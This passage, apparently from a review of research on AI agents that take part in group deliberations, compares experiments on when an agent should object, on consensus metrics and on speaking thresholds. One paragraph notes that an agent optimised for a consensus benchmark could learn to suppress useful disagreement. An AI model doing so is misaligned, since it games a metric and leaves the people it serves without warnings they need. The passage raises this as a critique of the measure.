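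In the hardest negotiations, where the parties defended their own interests, agreement rose by 10.65% with a mediator designed to recognize social problems and by 7.01% with a generic one. People who compared pairs of excerpts agreed with GPT-4.1 in 91% of cases about which excerpt showed more consensus, so the measure seems to track agreement fairly well.

But agreement is the wrong target for an agent that may need to object. A group that approves the contract without the guarantee would score well, and a correct objection would lower the score. ProMediate treats a sharp fall in consensus as a problem and measures how quickly the mediator responds. An agent trained to do well on this test could learn to suppress useful disagreement.

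Simulations are still useful for finding obvious failures, such as an agent that never speaks, and for comparing many settings before testing a few on people. They cannot show whether real people would check an objection, resent it or start ignoring the agent after three mistakes. The simulated negotiators do what the underlying model predicts, and nobody has shown that these predictions match how a tired committee behaves.

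### How the experiments compare

None of these experiments did all three things needed to answer directly when an agent should object: have the agent raise objections on its own initiative, vary how readily it spoke, and measure whether the group then decided correctly.

| Experiment | Did it test unprompted objections? | Did it measure correct decisions? | Did it vary the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
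| Córdova and colleagues | Yes, but mixed with summaries and nudges | Yes | No, it was always 70 |
| Schumann and colleagues | Partly, as some of Scout's facts challenged the group | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, but on a fixed schedule | No | No |
| Nixon and colleagues | No, the AI was a general teammate | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No, the AI was a mediator | No, only agreement between simulated parties | No |

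The two experiments that measured whether groups decided correctly support letting an agent speak unasked, but in both, the agent mainly helped people use or obtain information. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of counterarguments better, because their agent did little besides present counterarguments in half of the groups. However, they could measure only how people felt and whose preference prevailed.

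The tests of Jarvis and the "inner thoughts" agent varied how readily the agent spoke, but they measured people's preferences, not whether groups made better decisions. Córdova and colleagues chose a threshold of 70 using their scoring guide and some pilot conversations. Rescoring their transcripts could show how often the facilitator would have first spoken at 60 or 80, but not how the group would have replied, because every extra message changes the conversation that follows. Finding out whether 70 was too high or too low would require randomly assigning new groups to different thresholds.
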